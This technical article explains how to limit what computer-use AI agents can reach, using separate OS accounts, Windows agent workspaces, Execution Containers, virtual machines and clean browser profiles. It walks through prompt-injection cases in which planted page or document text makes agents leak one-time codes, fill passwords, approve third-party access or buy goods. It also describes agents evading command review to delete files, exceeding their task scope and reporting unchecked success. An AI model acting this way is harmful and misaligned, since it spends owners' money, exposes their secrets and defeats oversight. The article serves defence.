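# Least-privilege identities and secret isolation for AI agents that operate graphical interfaces

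## How agents operate a screen, and whose authority they use

A computer-use agent is an AI system that observes a graphical interface and operates it by clicking, typing and scrolling. Several large AI companies offer such models. They are useful for working in software that has no programming interface, such as an old desktop program or a supplier's website. But an agent working through a person's screen can normally reach whatever that person could. One remedy is to give the agent its own identity, with few permissions. Another is to keep secrets away from the model. A secret is any value that gives access to whoever knows it, such as a password, one-time code, key or card number.

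In a hypothetical case, a shop owner asks an agent to download an invoice from a supplier's portal and enter it in an accounting program. The task needs only the portal, the program and one folder. But the owner's PC runs under an administrator account, and its browser is logged in to 14 services, including the supplier's portal, and stores 90 passwords and 2 payment cards.

### The loop

A model cannot move a mouse. It takes in text and images and returns text, and an ordinary program, usually called the application, does the rest. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, sets out the cycle:

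1. The application sends the model the owner's request and a list of available actions, such as taking a screenshot, left-clicking or typing.
2. The model replies with an action, for instance a left click 512 pixels across and 742 pixels down.
3. The application performs the click on a desktop and returns the result, often a fresh screenshot.
4. The model reads the result and either requests another action or finishes with a written answer.

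Google's *Computer use* describes the same cycle, with a screenshot attached to the opening request. The model's context is everything it receives during the cycle: instructions, screenshots, page text, tool output and its own earlier output. Anthropic's sample code appends each reply and result to the messages it sends in the next round, so the context grows with every step. Screenshots capture whatever is on the screen, whether or not it is relevant to the task. If a private message pops up on the owner's screen while the agent is reading the invoice, the message enters the context too.

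Agents that work in a browser can observe a page in other ways. Anthropic's *Browser use tool* lets the model request the page's visible text or its accessibility tree, the outline of links, buttons and fields that browsers also supply to screen readers for blind users. Each line has a reference, such as "ref_2", so the model can ask to click a link without locating it in an image. Anthropic recommends references where a page has a usable tree, because they still work when the layout changes. It recommends coordinates for content that the tree does not describe, such as a remote-desktop window. One setting also returns elements outside the visible part of the page, so the model may read text that the owner, watching the same screen, does not see.

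A single reply can contain several actions. Claude, for example, can return a click, some typing and a screenshot together. Because one batch may complete a whole transaction, Anthropic advises developers who want a human to confirm consequential steps to place the check before each action. OpenAI goes further for its GPT-6 Astra model, recommending that developers let it write a short script, with loops and conditions, to operate the interface. Both approaches give an owner who supervises by watching the screen less time to object. The actions still run through the application, so a developer can write rules into it that refuse an action regardless of the model's output.

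### Whose click the website receives

In the OpenAI version of the loop, code called the action handler translates the model's request into browser or operating-system input. The supplier's portal then receives a request from the owner's browser with the owner's session cookie, a stored value that proves the user has already signed in. An ordinary request like this doesn't record who decided to click. The network address doesn't show this either, because sites receive the address of the machine or network that runs the browser, regardless of where the model runs.

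The operating system is in much the same position, because it checks which account a program runs under, and the agent's program runs under the owner's. A website can still guess at automation from the timing of clicks or from traces left by control software, and some operating systems mark synthetic input so that programs can check for it. These signals may show that software produced a click, but not whether the owner wanted it, and ordinary permission checks don't use them.

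Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) defines a principal as the entity to which a system grants authorizations, and hence as the unit of accountability. The portal treats the shop owner and the agent as one principal, so they have the same permissions, and its logs will attribute the agent's mistakes to the owner.

Some products work this way by design. Anthropic's extension for the Chrome browser shares the browser's login state, so the agent can use sites where the user has already signed in, according to Anthropic's *Chrome で Claude Code を使用する（ベータ版）*, a Japanese guide to the feature. The agent stops and asks for help when it reaches a login page, but it would not reach one in the 14 services the shop owner already has open. Anthropic also offers an agent for the Mac that works on the user's own machine "the way you would", according to its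 guide *Let Claude use your computer from the CLI*. This is convenient, and for some tasks it is the reason to use such an agent, but the agent starts with all of the user's access, whatever the task.

### Least privilege, ambient authority and the confused deputy

Least privilege is the rule that a program or person should hold only the permissions its task needs. It is one of eight design principles for computer security in Saltzer and Schroeder's paper. A backup program, for example, must read every file on a computer but write only to the backup disk. If its permissions are limited this way, a fault in the program or an intruder who takes it over could still expose the files, but could not change or delete the originals.

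Most desktop computers depart from least privilege through ambient authority, which is permission that comes automatically with the signed-in account rather than being granted for each action. A word processor opened to write a letter can typically also delete the user's photographs because it runs under the user's account, even though writing a letter doesn't require that access.

Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) gives the classic account of how ambient authority goes wrong, in a story he describes as nearly true. It takes place at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers in the 1970s. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code for the machine, in a directory called SYSX. The staff gave the compiler permission to write to files in that directory so that it could record usage statistics there. The company's billing records were in the same directory.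 The compiler also let each user name a file to receive debugging output, and one day a user named the billing file. The operating system checked the compiler's permission, which covered that file, and let the debugging output overwrite the billing records.

Hardy considers the obvious fixes and rejects each one. The compiler could not refuse files in other directories, because users had good reasons to name them. It could not refuse everything in SYSX, because some users had legitimate access there. A special check for the billing file would have left other sensitive files exposed. The general rules for opening a file had already grown to include fourteen "ands" and "ors". Hardy concluded that the compiler held authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the licence on its directory, and could not specify which one applied to a given write. Tymshare added a way to switch between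 the two, but some programs soon needed more than two.

Hardy's preferred solution was the capability, an unforgeable ticket that identifies a file and authorizes its use. The user hands the compiler a ticket for the debugging file, and a user with no right to the billing file has no ticket for it. UT Austin's lecture slides *The Confused Deputy* show a version of this for Unix-like systems, in which a small launcher program opens the debugging file and passes the compiler only that open file.

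The shop owner's agent is in a similar position to the compiler. The owner's request identifies an invoice, but the agent acts with the authority of the administrator account and the open sessions, which cover far more than invoices. Anyone who can put words on the agent's screen can try to direct it to a different target. This attack, called prompt injection, places text or images in material the agent reads to make it follow someone other than its user. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) describes such attacks as exploiting an "inherently confusable deputy", because a language model has no built-in distinction between instructions and data.

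An agent is harder to secure than Hardy's compiler, which wrote statistics in one part of its code and debugging output in another, so a programmer could have attached the right authority to each. The agent receives its owner's request and the words on a supplier's page in the same context, and both can influence the next click. Researchers are trying to restore the separation outside the model. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 128 papers, lists nine designs that separate privileges this way. The NCSC advises reducing the likelihood and impact of prompt injection attacks rather than hoping for a complete fix, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*. The agency suggests that a language model may be the wrong tool where a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

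### Excess authority

Reducing the impact means knowing how much the agent could do beyond its job. Let *R* be the set of all pairs of a resource and an action that the agent can reach, and *T* the set of pairs that its task requires. Its excess authority is the difference:

*E* = *R* − *T*

For the shop owner, a rough inventory looks like this:

| | Within reach | Needed for the invoice | Excess |
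|---|---|---|---|
| Services with open sessions | 14 | 1 | 13 |
| Saved passwords | 90 | 0 while the portal session lasts, otherwise 1 | 89 or 90 |
| Payment cards | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Programs | everything on the PC | 1 | all the others |
| Files | nearly everything, as administrator | 1 folder | nearly everything |

The inventory understates the problem in two ways. First, it counts the portal as needed, but the owner's login there may also allow the agent to place orders or change the delivery address. Those are separate pairs that belong to *E*. Second, it omits access the agent can gain by chaining actions. For example, an agent with access to the owner's email can request a password reset at a service outside the 14 and open the link that arrives.

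The definition has limits too. Nobody knows *T* exactly in advance. If the invoice is missing from the portal, the owner may want the agent to search the email account, and a tight restriction would make the task fail. The size of *E* is also a poor measure of danger, since access to one bank account can matter more than access to a dozen newsletters. Even an agent with no excess authority can enter the wrong amount in the accounts.

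A demonstration in OpenAI's guide illustrates what a very small *E* requires. The model has to open the details of a fictional parcel and report a locker number. The application permits only screenshots and a left click inside the rectangle of one control. It rechecks the position immediately before clicking, in case the page has moved, and blocks all the page's network requests. This works because the programmer knew the page beforehand. A supplier's portal changes without notice, so the shop owner needs broader limits that do not depend on where each button is.

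Vendors' general advice supports such limits. OpenAI tells developers to keep personal files and credentials out of the agent's environment and to allow only the sites the task requires. Anthropic suggests a dedicated virtual machine or container with minimal privileges. In its browser guide, it also recommends a dedicated low-privilege account for tasks that require a signed-in session.

### Where the harm comes from

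An agent can cause harm without an attacker, simply by making a mistake. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude sometimes proceeds as if an action had succeeded without checking the result. The shop owner's agent might click "Save", miss an error message and leave the invoice out of the books. A similar mistake can do more damage if the agent has more authority than it needs. For instance, a click in the wrong window could delete a customer's order. In 2026, agents also exceeded their assigned scope without an attacker directing them.

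An attacker can also misdirect the agent through prompt injection. For example, someone who can edit an invoice's remarks field could write there that the reader must first forward the latest bank statement to a given address. Anthropic has trained its models to resist such text, and classifiers scan what the tool returns for it, but the company still warns that Claude sometimes follows commands in content even when they conflict with the user's instructions. Kim and colleagues describe EchoLeak, a real attack on a different kind of assistant, in which a malicious document in a business email caused the system to send sensitive data to the attacker's server without the user clicking anything.

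Least privilege mainly limits the damage from errors and injection. In Kim and colleagues' scheme, the sensitivity of an agent's access and the range of its actions determine how severe a failure becomes, while its freedom to plan its own steps is the main cause of failures. Moving the shop owner's agent to a restricted account would leave it about as likely to misread a page or obey planted text, but it could do much less damage when it did.

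The remaining source of harm is that someone reads a secret from the agent's context or logs, which can happen even if the agent does nothing wrong. If a password is visible in a screenshot, the application sends it to the model's provider with the rest of the image. OpenAI cautions that turning off storage in its example code does not end every form of data retention, and the developer's own logs may hold another copy. An employee or intruder could find the password in those records, or an attacker could use prompt injection to make the agent repeat it. Restrictions on the agent's clicks then do little, because whoever has the password can try it from another computer, even long after the agent has finished its task.

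## Running the agent under its own operating-system account

Operating systems have long kept several people's work separate on one machine, and they can do the same for an agent. The owner creates an account for the agent and chooses which files that account can open. The operating system then blocks access to all other files, regardless of the model's output. The amount of protection depends on what the agent still shares with the owner, and a shared desktop removes most of it.

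### What a program inherits at sign-in

When the shop owner signs in to Windows, the system creates an access token that records the owner's identity, group memberships and any special privileges. Every program the owner starts gets a copy, as does every program those programs start. IlSoftware.it's *Windows 11 mette gli agenti AI in sandbox* points out that if an agent launches a command interpreter such as PowerShell, the new process can use whatever the same identity can reach unless another control prevents it. macOS and Linux do much the same with numeric user and group IDs.

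Each file has an access control list that specifies what particular accounts and groups may do with it. When a program tries to open the file, Windows compares the token with the list. The result normally doesn't depend on which program is opening the file or why, so the invoice agent and the owner's word processor get the same access.

Administrator rights add the power to install software for everyone, change other accounts and open other people's files. Windows limits these powers through User Account Control, which runs an administrator's programs with a weaker token until the owner approves a prompt. By default, the prompt appears on a protected screen that ordinary programs can't click, so an agent can't approve its own request. But the default setting also lets an administrator change many Windows settings without a prompt, on the assumption that a person chose to do so, and Windows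 can treat an agent's clicks as that person's. Making the owner's account a standard one closes this gap, though the owner must then occasionally type an administrator password. Even then, the agent can still reach the owner's files, open sessions and saved passwords.

Stored credentials are also tied to the account. Windows encrypts many of them with keys that depend on the user's sign-in, and a program running as that user can generally get them decrypted without the user noticing. The encryption protects them from other accounts on the same PC, but not from an agent that runs as the owner. Key files that developers keep in their home folders are often even easier to obtain, since any program running under the account can read them. Browsers also store their data under the account, with some protections of their own.

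### Four places to run the agent

The shop owner could run the invoice agent in four ways. The table assumes that the owner gives the agent's account access to one folder and nothing else.

| Arrangement | Owner's files | Owner's windows and clipboard | Owner's stored credentials | Administrator rights | What the agent and owner still share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's administrator session | All | Yes | Usable | Yes, some after a prompt | Everything |
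| Standard account, owner's desktop | One folder directly, others through the owner's windows | Yes | Usable through the owner's open programs | None of its own | Desktop, kernel, programs, network |
| Separate account, separate session | One folder, plus folders open to every account | No | No | No | Kernel, programs, network |
| Separate virtual machine | Only what the owner copies or shares | No, unless the owner turns on clipboard sharing | No | At most inside the virtual machine | Hardware, usually the network |

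An agent with its own standard account can still reach the owner's files if it shares the owner's desktop. Windows can start a single program as a different user, and its window then appears beside the owner's other windows. If the agent runs this way and its account has no permission for the folder with the bank statements, Windows blocks it from opening a statement directly. But if the owner already has a statement open, the agent can read it from a screenshot. It can also click on the owner's File Explorer window and copy the statement into the shared folder. File Explorer runs as the owner, so Windows checks the owner's permissions and allows the copy.

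This is Hardy's confused deputy again, with File Explorer in the role of the compiler. The agent could also type a command into a window that belongs to the owner, which would run with the owner's authority. If the owner copies a password from a password manager, the agent can read it from the clipboard by pasting it into a text box.

Windows has one barrier between programs on the same desktop. It gives each program an integrity level and stops programs from sending input to those at a higher level, which keeps an ordinary program from clicking in an administrator's tool. But ordinary programs from two different accounts run at the same level, so the barrier doesn't separate the agent from the owner.

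A separate session solves the problem because each session has its own desktop, clipboard and input. The agent's screenshots show only its own windows, and its clicks can't land on the owner's. The owner can set this up by hand by creating a second account and switching to it without signing out of the first, but ordinary editions of Windows display only one session at a time, and screenshots and simulated clicks often stop working in a background session. The owner would therefore have to stop using the PC while the agent fetched its invoice.

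### Windows agent accounts and the agent workspace

Microsoft announced a ready-made version in October 2025 and was gradually rolling it out to testers by mid-November. Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) introduced agent accounts alongside Copilot Actions, an experimental agent that clicks, types and scrolls in Windows programs. The details appear in Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025), last updated that December, which describes a preview for people who test early versions of Windows. The arrangement works like this:

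1. An administrator turns on a setting called "Experimental agentic features", which is off by default. Turning it on enables the feature for every user of the device.
2. Windows creates a standard account for the agent, with no administrator rights. Each agent has its own account and permissions.
3. The agent starts in an agent workspace, a separate Windows session with its own desktop. It can work there while the owner continues to use the PC.
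4. If the agent asks for files in the owner's personal folders, Windows asks the owner for consent. The resulting access appears in the folder's ordinary access control settings.
5. The owner can watch the agent, take over or withdraw its access. Copilot Actions may also ask for approval before a sensitive step.

Windows treats the agent as a second user of the PC. Microsoft lists a known issue in which Windows shows the warning "someone else is still using this PC" at shutdown if Copilot Actions has a conversation open.

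The file permissions are coarser than the shop owner needs. They cover read and write access to six folders in the owner's profile: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. In the earliest previews, the owner could restrict these folders only by turning the whole feature off. Later builds ask by default and let the owner choose "Allow Always", "Ask every time" or "Never allow" for each agent, but the choice applies to all six folders together. If the invoices are in Documents, approving the request also lets the agent read and overwrite the tax returns beside them and the passport scan in Pictures.

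Microsoft says an owner can share a folder with an agent account in the same way as with a relative or co-worker. For stricter control, the shop owner could put the invoices in a folder outside the six, give the agent's account access to it and choose "Never allow" for the rest. This takes a little knowledge of Windows permissions, and many users will probably click "Allow" instead.

Whatever the owner chooses, the agent can use any program installed for all users and open any folder that all authenticated users may open, such as the public user profile. An owner can, however, install programs for particular users or only for agents. Some accounting programs keep their company files in the public documents folder so that everyone in the office can use them. A folder created directly on drive C normally lets every signed-in account change its contents, so a shop owner who keeps the books in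 "C:\Accounts" would have to tighten its permissions before the separate account protected the books. External drives in the common exFAT format store no file permissions.

Agents also reach data through connectors, small programs that link a model to applications or system tools using a common standard, the Model Context Protocol. A connector running under the owner's account would let the agent bypass the limits of its own account. Windows therefore runs registered connectors in a separate session under an agent account by default, according to Microsoft's developer documentation.

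Microsoft says the agent workspace rests on recognised security boundaries, which means it commits to treating any bypass as a flaw to fix. This is a stronger commitment than a promise that the model will behave, but it is still a design commitment for a preview. Microsoft said later releases would have stricter rules for agent accounts.

### Microsoft Execution Containers

In June 2026, Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) presented a preview of Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), a set of tools that developers of other agents can build into their own products to limit what untrusted code can do. A developer lists the files and network destinations that a task needs, and MXC enforces the list, which the agent cannot edit, through one of several kinds of container.

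The lightest kind, a process container, restricts a program within the owner's session. It suits a coding agent that needs to run a script quickly. It is a poor fit for a computer-use agent, which needs a desktop to click on, because giving it access to the owner's desktop would leave the earlier problem in place. A session container has its own account and separates the agent from the owner's desktop, clipboard, input devices and active sessions. Microsoft says this reduces the risk of fake windows, injected input and data leaking between sessions.

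In the notes published with the June preview's code, Microsoft warned that "no MXC profiles should be treated as security boundaries currently" and that some generated rules were too permissive. Session containers were experimental and needed a test version of Windows. On Windows, developers could list folders as readable or writable but could not yet list exceptions to block. Origin, which examined the code as an outside reader, described how the isolation worked but did not claim that it would hold.

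MXC became generally available on 7 October 2026. Microsoft's announcement, *Microsoft Execution Containers*, gives the example of a coding agent that may change a website's files but only read the server's configuration. If the agent tried to change the configuration because that seemed the quickest way to finish, the container would block it.

It is not certain that the release supports interactive sessions for computer-use agents. In June, Microsoft said that the initial release would support only non-interactive sessions, with more to follow. In ordinary Windows usage, a non-interactive program, such as a background service, has no desktop that a person can see or use, which would rule out most work with screenshots and clicks. Press accounts of the October release suggest that this had changed. Clubic's *Microsoft veut empêcher les agents IA de faire n'importe quoi* describes session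 containers with their own graphical environment, in which agents can interact with applications, and IlSoftware.it recommends them for agents that need a graphical interface. Neither account is confirmation from Microsoft that it had lifted the restriction. Developers should test whether an agent can take a screenshot, click and hand control to a person in the Windows version that customers will use.

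Microsoft planned to add controls for identifying agents across a company later. In October, it announced that Entra, its identity service for organisations, and Agent 365, its system for managing agents, would "soon" help to distinguish an agent's activity from a person's. Exame's *Microsoft traz novas ferramentas de IA para o Windows* (2026) also reported that these controls were deferred, along with policies through Intune, Microsoft's device-management service. Millward's *Microsoft’s AI-Powered Windows Strategy* (2026) says the promised Intune policies are for process containers, the kind that helps a computer-use agent least. In late November 2026, Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* still used the future tense for Entra.

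This is a small loss for a shop with one PC. In the June design, Windows can give a session container a local identity instead of an Entra one and attribute the container's activity to that identity, which distinguishes the agent's work from the owner's. A company with hundreds of PCs has more reason to wait for the central controls.

MXC could also help a developer find out which permissions a task needs. Clubic describes three modes. "Enforcement" blocks anything outside the rules. "Learning" also blocks it but records each attempt, and "Permissive" records the attempt and lets it through. A developer can run a task, read the report and add the missing permissions. The reports exist only for process containers on Windows, so someone preparing a session container for the invoice agent has to find out which permissions it needs by trial and error.

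MXC protects only the agents whose developers adopt it, and only the parts they place inside it. GitHub Copilot and OpenAI's Codex supported it at release, and Anthropic's Claude Code was among those due to follow. In Microsoft's coding-agent example, the agent runs in the user's session, while its tool calls and generated code can run in containers. In another demonstration, MXC confines the shell commands of Sai, an agent from Simular, to one folder. Neither arrangement limits the agent's clicks on the user's desktop. Knowing that a product uses MXC is therefore not enough to tell whether the part that operates the screen has its own account.

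### macOS and Linux

macOS also separates users, and a standard account there normally can't open another user's Documents folder. On top of this it has permissions for individual apps. An app needs the Screen Recording permission to capture other programs' windows and the Accessibility permission to click and type in them. An agent that works on a Mac's desktop generally needs both.

These permissions determine which app may view and control the screen, but do little to limit what it views or controls. An owner who grants both so that the agent can use the accounting program also exposes the email window. macOS shows a separate prompt before an app opens files in Desktop, Documents or Downloads, but an agent that can click in Finder, the Mac's file manager, can often reach the same files without triggering it. Running the agent in a second macOS account with its own login session avoids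 this exposure, and the owner can still watch the session through macOS screen sharing.

On Linux, the isolation that a separate account provides depends largely on the display system. Under the older system, X11, any program connected to the display can usually capture other windows, record keystrokes and send false input. A program from another account needs permission to connect, but once connected it has almost the same access as the owner's programs. Wayland, which has replaced X11 as the default on most major desktop distributions, keeps programs from seeing each other's windows. An agent normally has to request screen capture or remote control through a system service, which asks the user for permission.

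Wayland also has gaps. Older programs often run through a compatibility layer in which they can still observe one another, and some Wayland desktops let programs capture the screen without asking the user. Wayland doesn't protect files either, so two programs under one account can still read each other's data. But a separate graphical session is fairly easy to create on Linux. An administrator can give the agent its own user account and a virtual display that exists only in memory. The owner can view this display through remote-desktop software, and the agent never has to connect to the owner's display.

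### Separate machines

Accounts on one PC share a kernel, the core of the operating system that enforces every permission described so far. A flaw in the kernel can let a program under a standard account gain full control of the machine, and Microsoft fixes flaws of this type in most of its monthly updates. An attacker must first run code on the PC, which is realistic if planted text can get the agent to download and open a program. In its June announcement, Microsoft cites research showing that language models are developing the ability to escape sandboxes, and gives this as a reason for adding very small virtual machines to MXC. The virtual machines were still experimental in October.

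A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel. An attacker who takes over the system inside it must still break through the hypervisor, the software that separates the virtual machine from the real computer. This is generally harder than breaking through a full operating system, because the hypervisor offers less to attack. The owner can also delete the virtual machine after the task, along with anything an attacker left in it.

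Convenience features can weaken the separation. By default, Windows Sandbox, a disposable virtual machine included in the professional editions of Windows, shares the clipboard with the owner's desktop and connects to the network. A virtual machine on the shop's network may also be able to reach the office file server. If the owner maps the whole Documents folder into the virtual machine, the agent gets roughly the access that one of Microsoft's six-folder approvals would have given it.

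The agent can also run on a remote machine. Windows 365 for Agents, which Microsoft made generally available in 2026, runs the agent in Microsoft's data centres, on a Windows computer that the customer's IT department manages. If an attacker takes over the agent, the damage should stay within a disposable machine that holds none of the owner's files. Microsoft's *Windows 365 at Ignite 2026* (2026) reports that the company's own business operations team uses the service to process high-volume transactions.

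Customers give up some of that separation when they use two features from the same November update. One, in preview, lets agents use their own identities to reach applications on a company's internal network. The other, in private preview, provides persistent machines for long-running work. Both make the service more useful, since many old business programs run only on internal networks. But a persistent machine can accumulate files and sign-ins, and a machine that can reach the accounting server can damage the accounting records. The separation then depends on what the agent's identity is allowed to do on the systems it can reach.

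Anthropic advises developers to use a dedicated machine, but its own Mac agent and Chrome extension work on the user's desktop and in the user's browser. These products help people with work already on their screens, and moving that work to an empty machine would defeat the purpose. The risk that prompted the advice is no smaller on a personal desktop, which usually holds more worth stealing than a developer's test machine, but the owner gains the chance to watch and intervene.

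### What approval prompts can and can't replace

Many products rely on asking the user before a risky action, which is easier to add than a separate account. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) bears on how far such prompts can replace accounts. It compared permission and review settings, not operating-system accounts, in three coding agents that work mainly through commands (OpenAI's Codex, the open-source OpenCode and Google's Gemini CLI). Its figures therefore don't transfer to agents that operate graphical interfaces, but its method and main distinction do.

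The researchers listed 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the project folder or reading a file of credentials. For each of 13 configurations, they worked out which outcomes were possible and the smallest group of principals that could bring each one about. A principal here might be the user, the agent or a second model that reviews requests. They then calculated two numbers:

*v* = possible outcomes ÷ all listed outcomes

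*m* = the average, over the possible outcomes, of the smallest number of principals who must act together

The first is close to a measure of *R*, the agent's reach, over a fixed list. In the Codex mode that asks the user for approval, 597 of the 599 outcomes were possible, so *v* was 0.997. The agent could bring about 318 of them alone and needed the user for the other 279, which gives

*m* = (318 × 1 + 279 × 2) ÷ 597 ≈ 1.467

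In the Full Access mode, the agent could cause all 599 outcomes by itself, so *m* was 1. Requiring approval had barely reduced the number of possible outcomes, but nearly half of them then needed a second principal. That helps only if the person reads the approval prompts, and the paper cites an Anthropic report that people accept most of them.

Removing a capability had a much larger effect, but only when the researchers found no other route to the same result. Gemini's planning mode removes the command line, and possible outcomes fell from 552 to 76. OpenCode's planning mode restricts the built-in file editor but leaves the command line, and the agent could still reach the same 537 outcomes as in its normal mode.

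In a file-deletion test by Chen and colleagues, Codex's sandbox still protected files outside the project folder after the agent bypassed command review. Codex recognises a forced delete command and, depending on the settings, sends it for review or rejects it. The agent could avoid this check by opening an approved command shell and then sending the deletion into it, where Codex did not check again. This let the agent delete files inside the project folder without review, but the sandbox stopped it from deleting files outside. OpenCode had no sandbox around its shell, and a similar trick let the agent delete an outside file on its own. The researchers reported the bypasses to both projects in September 2026 and do not claim that the maintainers have confirmed them.

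Such a count gives every outcome equal weight and measures whether each is possible, not how likely it is. The researchers may also have missed routes, in which case the true reach is larger.

On the shop owner's PC, an instruction in the agent program never to open the bank-statement folder works like Codex's command check. The agent might still reach the folder through a command line or another program's file dialog. Running the agent under a separate account in its own session blocks all these routes, because Windows denies that account access to the files themselves. Prompts remain useful for actions that the account must permit, such as saving an entry in the accounts, because file permissions can't block a wrong amount while allowing a correct one.

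### Cost and gain

To set up a separate account, the shop owner mostly has to find out what the invoice task depends on. The accounting program has to run under a standard account, which some old programs cannot do, and its licence may cover only one user. The owner has to find where the program keeps its data and give the agent access to both that and the invoice folder. Someone must also sign the agent in to the supplier's portal. Afterwards, the owner can no longer point to something on the screen and ask the agent to deal with it.

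In return, the agent starts without the owner's open sessions, saved passwords and payment cards, and needs only its own session at the portal. It can access only the folders the owner chose and those open to every account, rather than nearly everything on the PC. An agent that misreads a window can no longer delete the owner's photographs, and planted text can't make it open the owner's email. For a weekly task, this seems well worth an afternoon of setup. For a single invoice, watching the agent closely or downloading the file by hand may be more sensible.

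Whether a full virtual machine is worth using depends on what the agent reads and what else is on the PC. If the agent handles documents from a few known suppliers, a separate session on an up-to-date machine is probably enough, and the kernel flaw is a risk the owner already takes with other software. If it opens attachments from strangers or installs programs, the owner has good reason to use a separate machine and keep it off the office network. In either case, changing only the account while leaving the agent on the owner's desktop is hard to recommend, because it requires much of the same setup and still lets the agent see and use the owner's windows.

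## What a browser profile gives the agent

An agent with its own operating-system account starts with an empty browser. Many owners will instead install an extension in the browser they already use or add a second browser profile. What the agent can access then depends mainly on the profile, which holds the stored state of one browser user, including cookies, saved passwords, cards, history and extensions.

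### What a profile holds

The broadest access comes from a developer feature that attaches a coding agent to a running copy of Chrome. According to Google's *Connect your AI agent to your personal browser with auto-connect*, the agent can then read all the data in the profile, including open tabs, cookies and whatever sites have stored in the browser. An agent that only looks at pages and clicks has no such direct access, but it can get much the same use out of the profile by operating the browser. The shop owner's profile offers it the following:

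| Item | What the agent can do with it | What may still stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Session cookies | Act as the owner on 14 services | A site that asks for the password again before a sensitive change |
| Saved passwords | Sign in to further services when the browser fills the form | A second factor, or a browser prompt before filling |
| Autofill addresses | Enter the owner's name, home address and phone number in a form | Usually nothing |
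| Saved cards | Pay at a shop the owner has never used | A request for the security code or a fingerprint, or a check by the bank |
| History | Learn which bank, clinic or lender the owner uses | Nothing, unless the owner clears it |
| Site permissions | Turn on the camera or microphone on a site the owner once allowed | Someone who notices the indicator |
| Synced data | Use passwords and cards saved on the owner's other devices, and change them there | Turning sync off |
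| Unlocked extensions | Use a password manager as the owner would | The extension's own prompts, or locking it |

A session cookie is a bearer token, a digital credential that works for anyone who has a copy. The browser attaches the cookie to every request, so an agent can place an order or change a delivery address without seeing the cookie or being able to pass it on. A debugging connection like the one in Google's guide also exposes the cookie's value, and a thief who copies it can often continue the session from another computer until the session ends. When OpenAI retired its Atlas browser in August 2026, it told users in *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* to treat exported cookie and session files as sensitive data.

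An agent can also use a session to give someone else access. Many services let a signed-in user approve an outside application, which then keeps its own access until the user revokes it. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026) reports that text planted in web pages made browser agents approve access not mentioned in their task. In one test case, the agent had a read-only task and reached the approval page on a second site. Clearing the browser's cookies afterwards would not normally revoke such an approval.

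The 90 saved passwords give the agent access to more than the 14 open sessions. If each open service accounts for one password, the agent could try to sign in to another 76 services. One-time codes are the usual obstacle, but some services send them by email, and the owner's email account is among the open sessions. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) describes how Brave's security team hid instructions on a web page and got Perplexity's Comet browser to fetch one-time passwords from email, although the user had only asked for a summary of the page. For this owner, the email session is probably more useful to an attacker than most of the others combined.

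Moving the passwords into a separate password manager doesn't help if its browser extension stays unlocked. *Security advisory for AI-assisted browsing interactions with the 1Password browser extension* (Hall and Sen, 2026) describes a scenario that researchers at the security company Zenity reported to 1Password. An attacker plants text in a document or calendar invitation to steer the user's AI assistant, which can then make the unlocked extension fill in a login. The assistant may also open the 1Password website, where the extension signs it in automatically, and then view or edit items in the vault.

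Some of the extension's limits still apply. It fills a password only on the sites saved with that item, and it handles one item at a time. Cards and contact details require a confirmation that a web page can't hide or cover. Hall and Sen advise users to turn off automatic sign-in to the website and to lock the extension when browsing untrusted content. Locking protects better when the agent controls the whole desktop, because the agent might be able to click a confirmation itself.

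### Seeing a card number and spending money

A person who learns a card's number, expiry date and security code can try it at any shop. An agent that never sees the number can still spend money at a shop that has the card on file:

1. The owner buys something once and lets the shop keep the card. The shop or its payment company stores the details.
2. For the next order, the browser sends the session cookie and the contents of the basket. The card number doesn't leave the shop's systems.
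3. The shop charges the card. The bank may ask the cardholder to approve the payment, but many repeat purchases go through without this.

The agent usually sees only the last few digits of a saved card. *SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows a shop page that displays a saved card as four digits, beneath a customer review containing planted instructions. It also gives the example of an advertisement that makes an agent buy something with a saved payment method. Hiding the four digits from the model would protect a small piece of private information, but the agent could still click "Buy" and charge the card.

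Suppose that 4 of the shop owner's 14 services keep a card on file (the supplier's portal, an office-supplies shop, a parcel carrier and an advertising platform) and that the bank is another of the 14. If the owner deletes both cards from the browser, the agent can no longer use them to pay at a new shop, but it can still spend at those four services and perhaps make a transfer at the bank. With a new profile signed in only to the portal, the agent can spend at just one of the five. Removing the card from the portal account stops card payments there, but a trade supplier may well ship goods on credit and bill the shop later. To prevent that, the owner needs a portal login that can't place orders.

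The browser may add its own check. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, writes that Google's agent for Chrome will "try to pause" before completing a purchase and either ask permission or leave the last step to the user. The pause depends partly on software recognising that a click is a purchase, which is harder on an unfamiliar ordering page than on a standard checkout. Payment tokens made for agents instead limit what the credential itself can buy.

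### Personal, clean and remote browsers

An agent's browser can start with the owner's profile, with an empty one on the same PC, or on a remote machine. The typical differences are:

| | Extension in the personal profile | Clean browser on the owner's PC | Remote browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Services open at the start | All 14 | None | None, or those kept from earlier remote sessions |
| Owner's saved passwords and cards | Available for filling | Not available | Not available |
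| Camera and microphone | Available on sites the owner has allowed | Need new permission | The owner's devices are out of reach |
| Files on the PC | Depends on the extension's permissions | Often readable | Out of reach, except files the owner uploads |

In *Mind the Web*, Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues (2025) tested four agents that fit this scheme. Do Browser was an extension in the user's own browser, and Browser Use opened a clean browser on the user's PC. OpenOperator and OpenAI's Operator ran remotely, and the latter could keep logins between sessions. The researchers built a travel website, posted comments on it as an attacker would, and asked the agents to do ordinary tasks such as summarizing the page. They wrote the comments to look like help with the task rather than orders to ignore the user.

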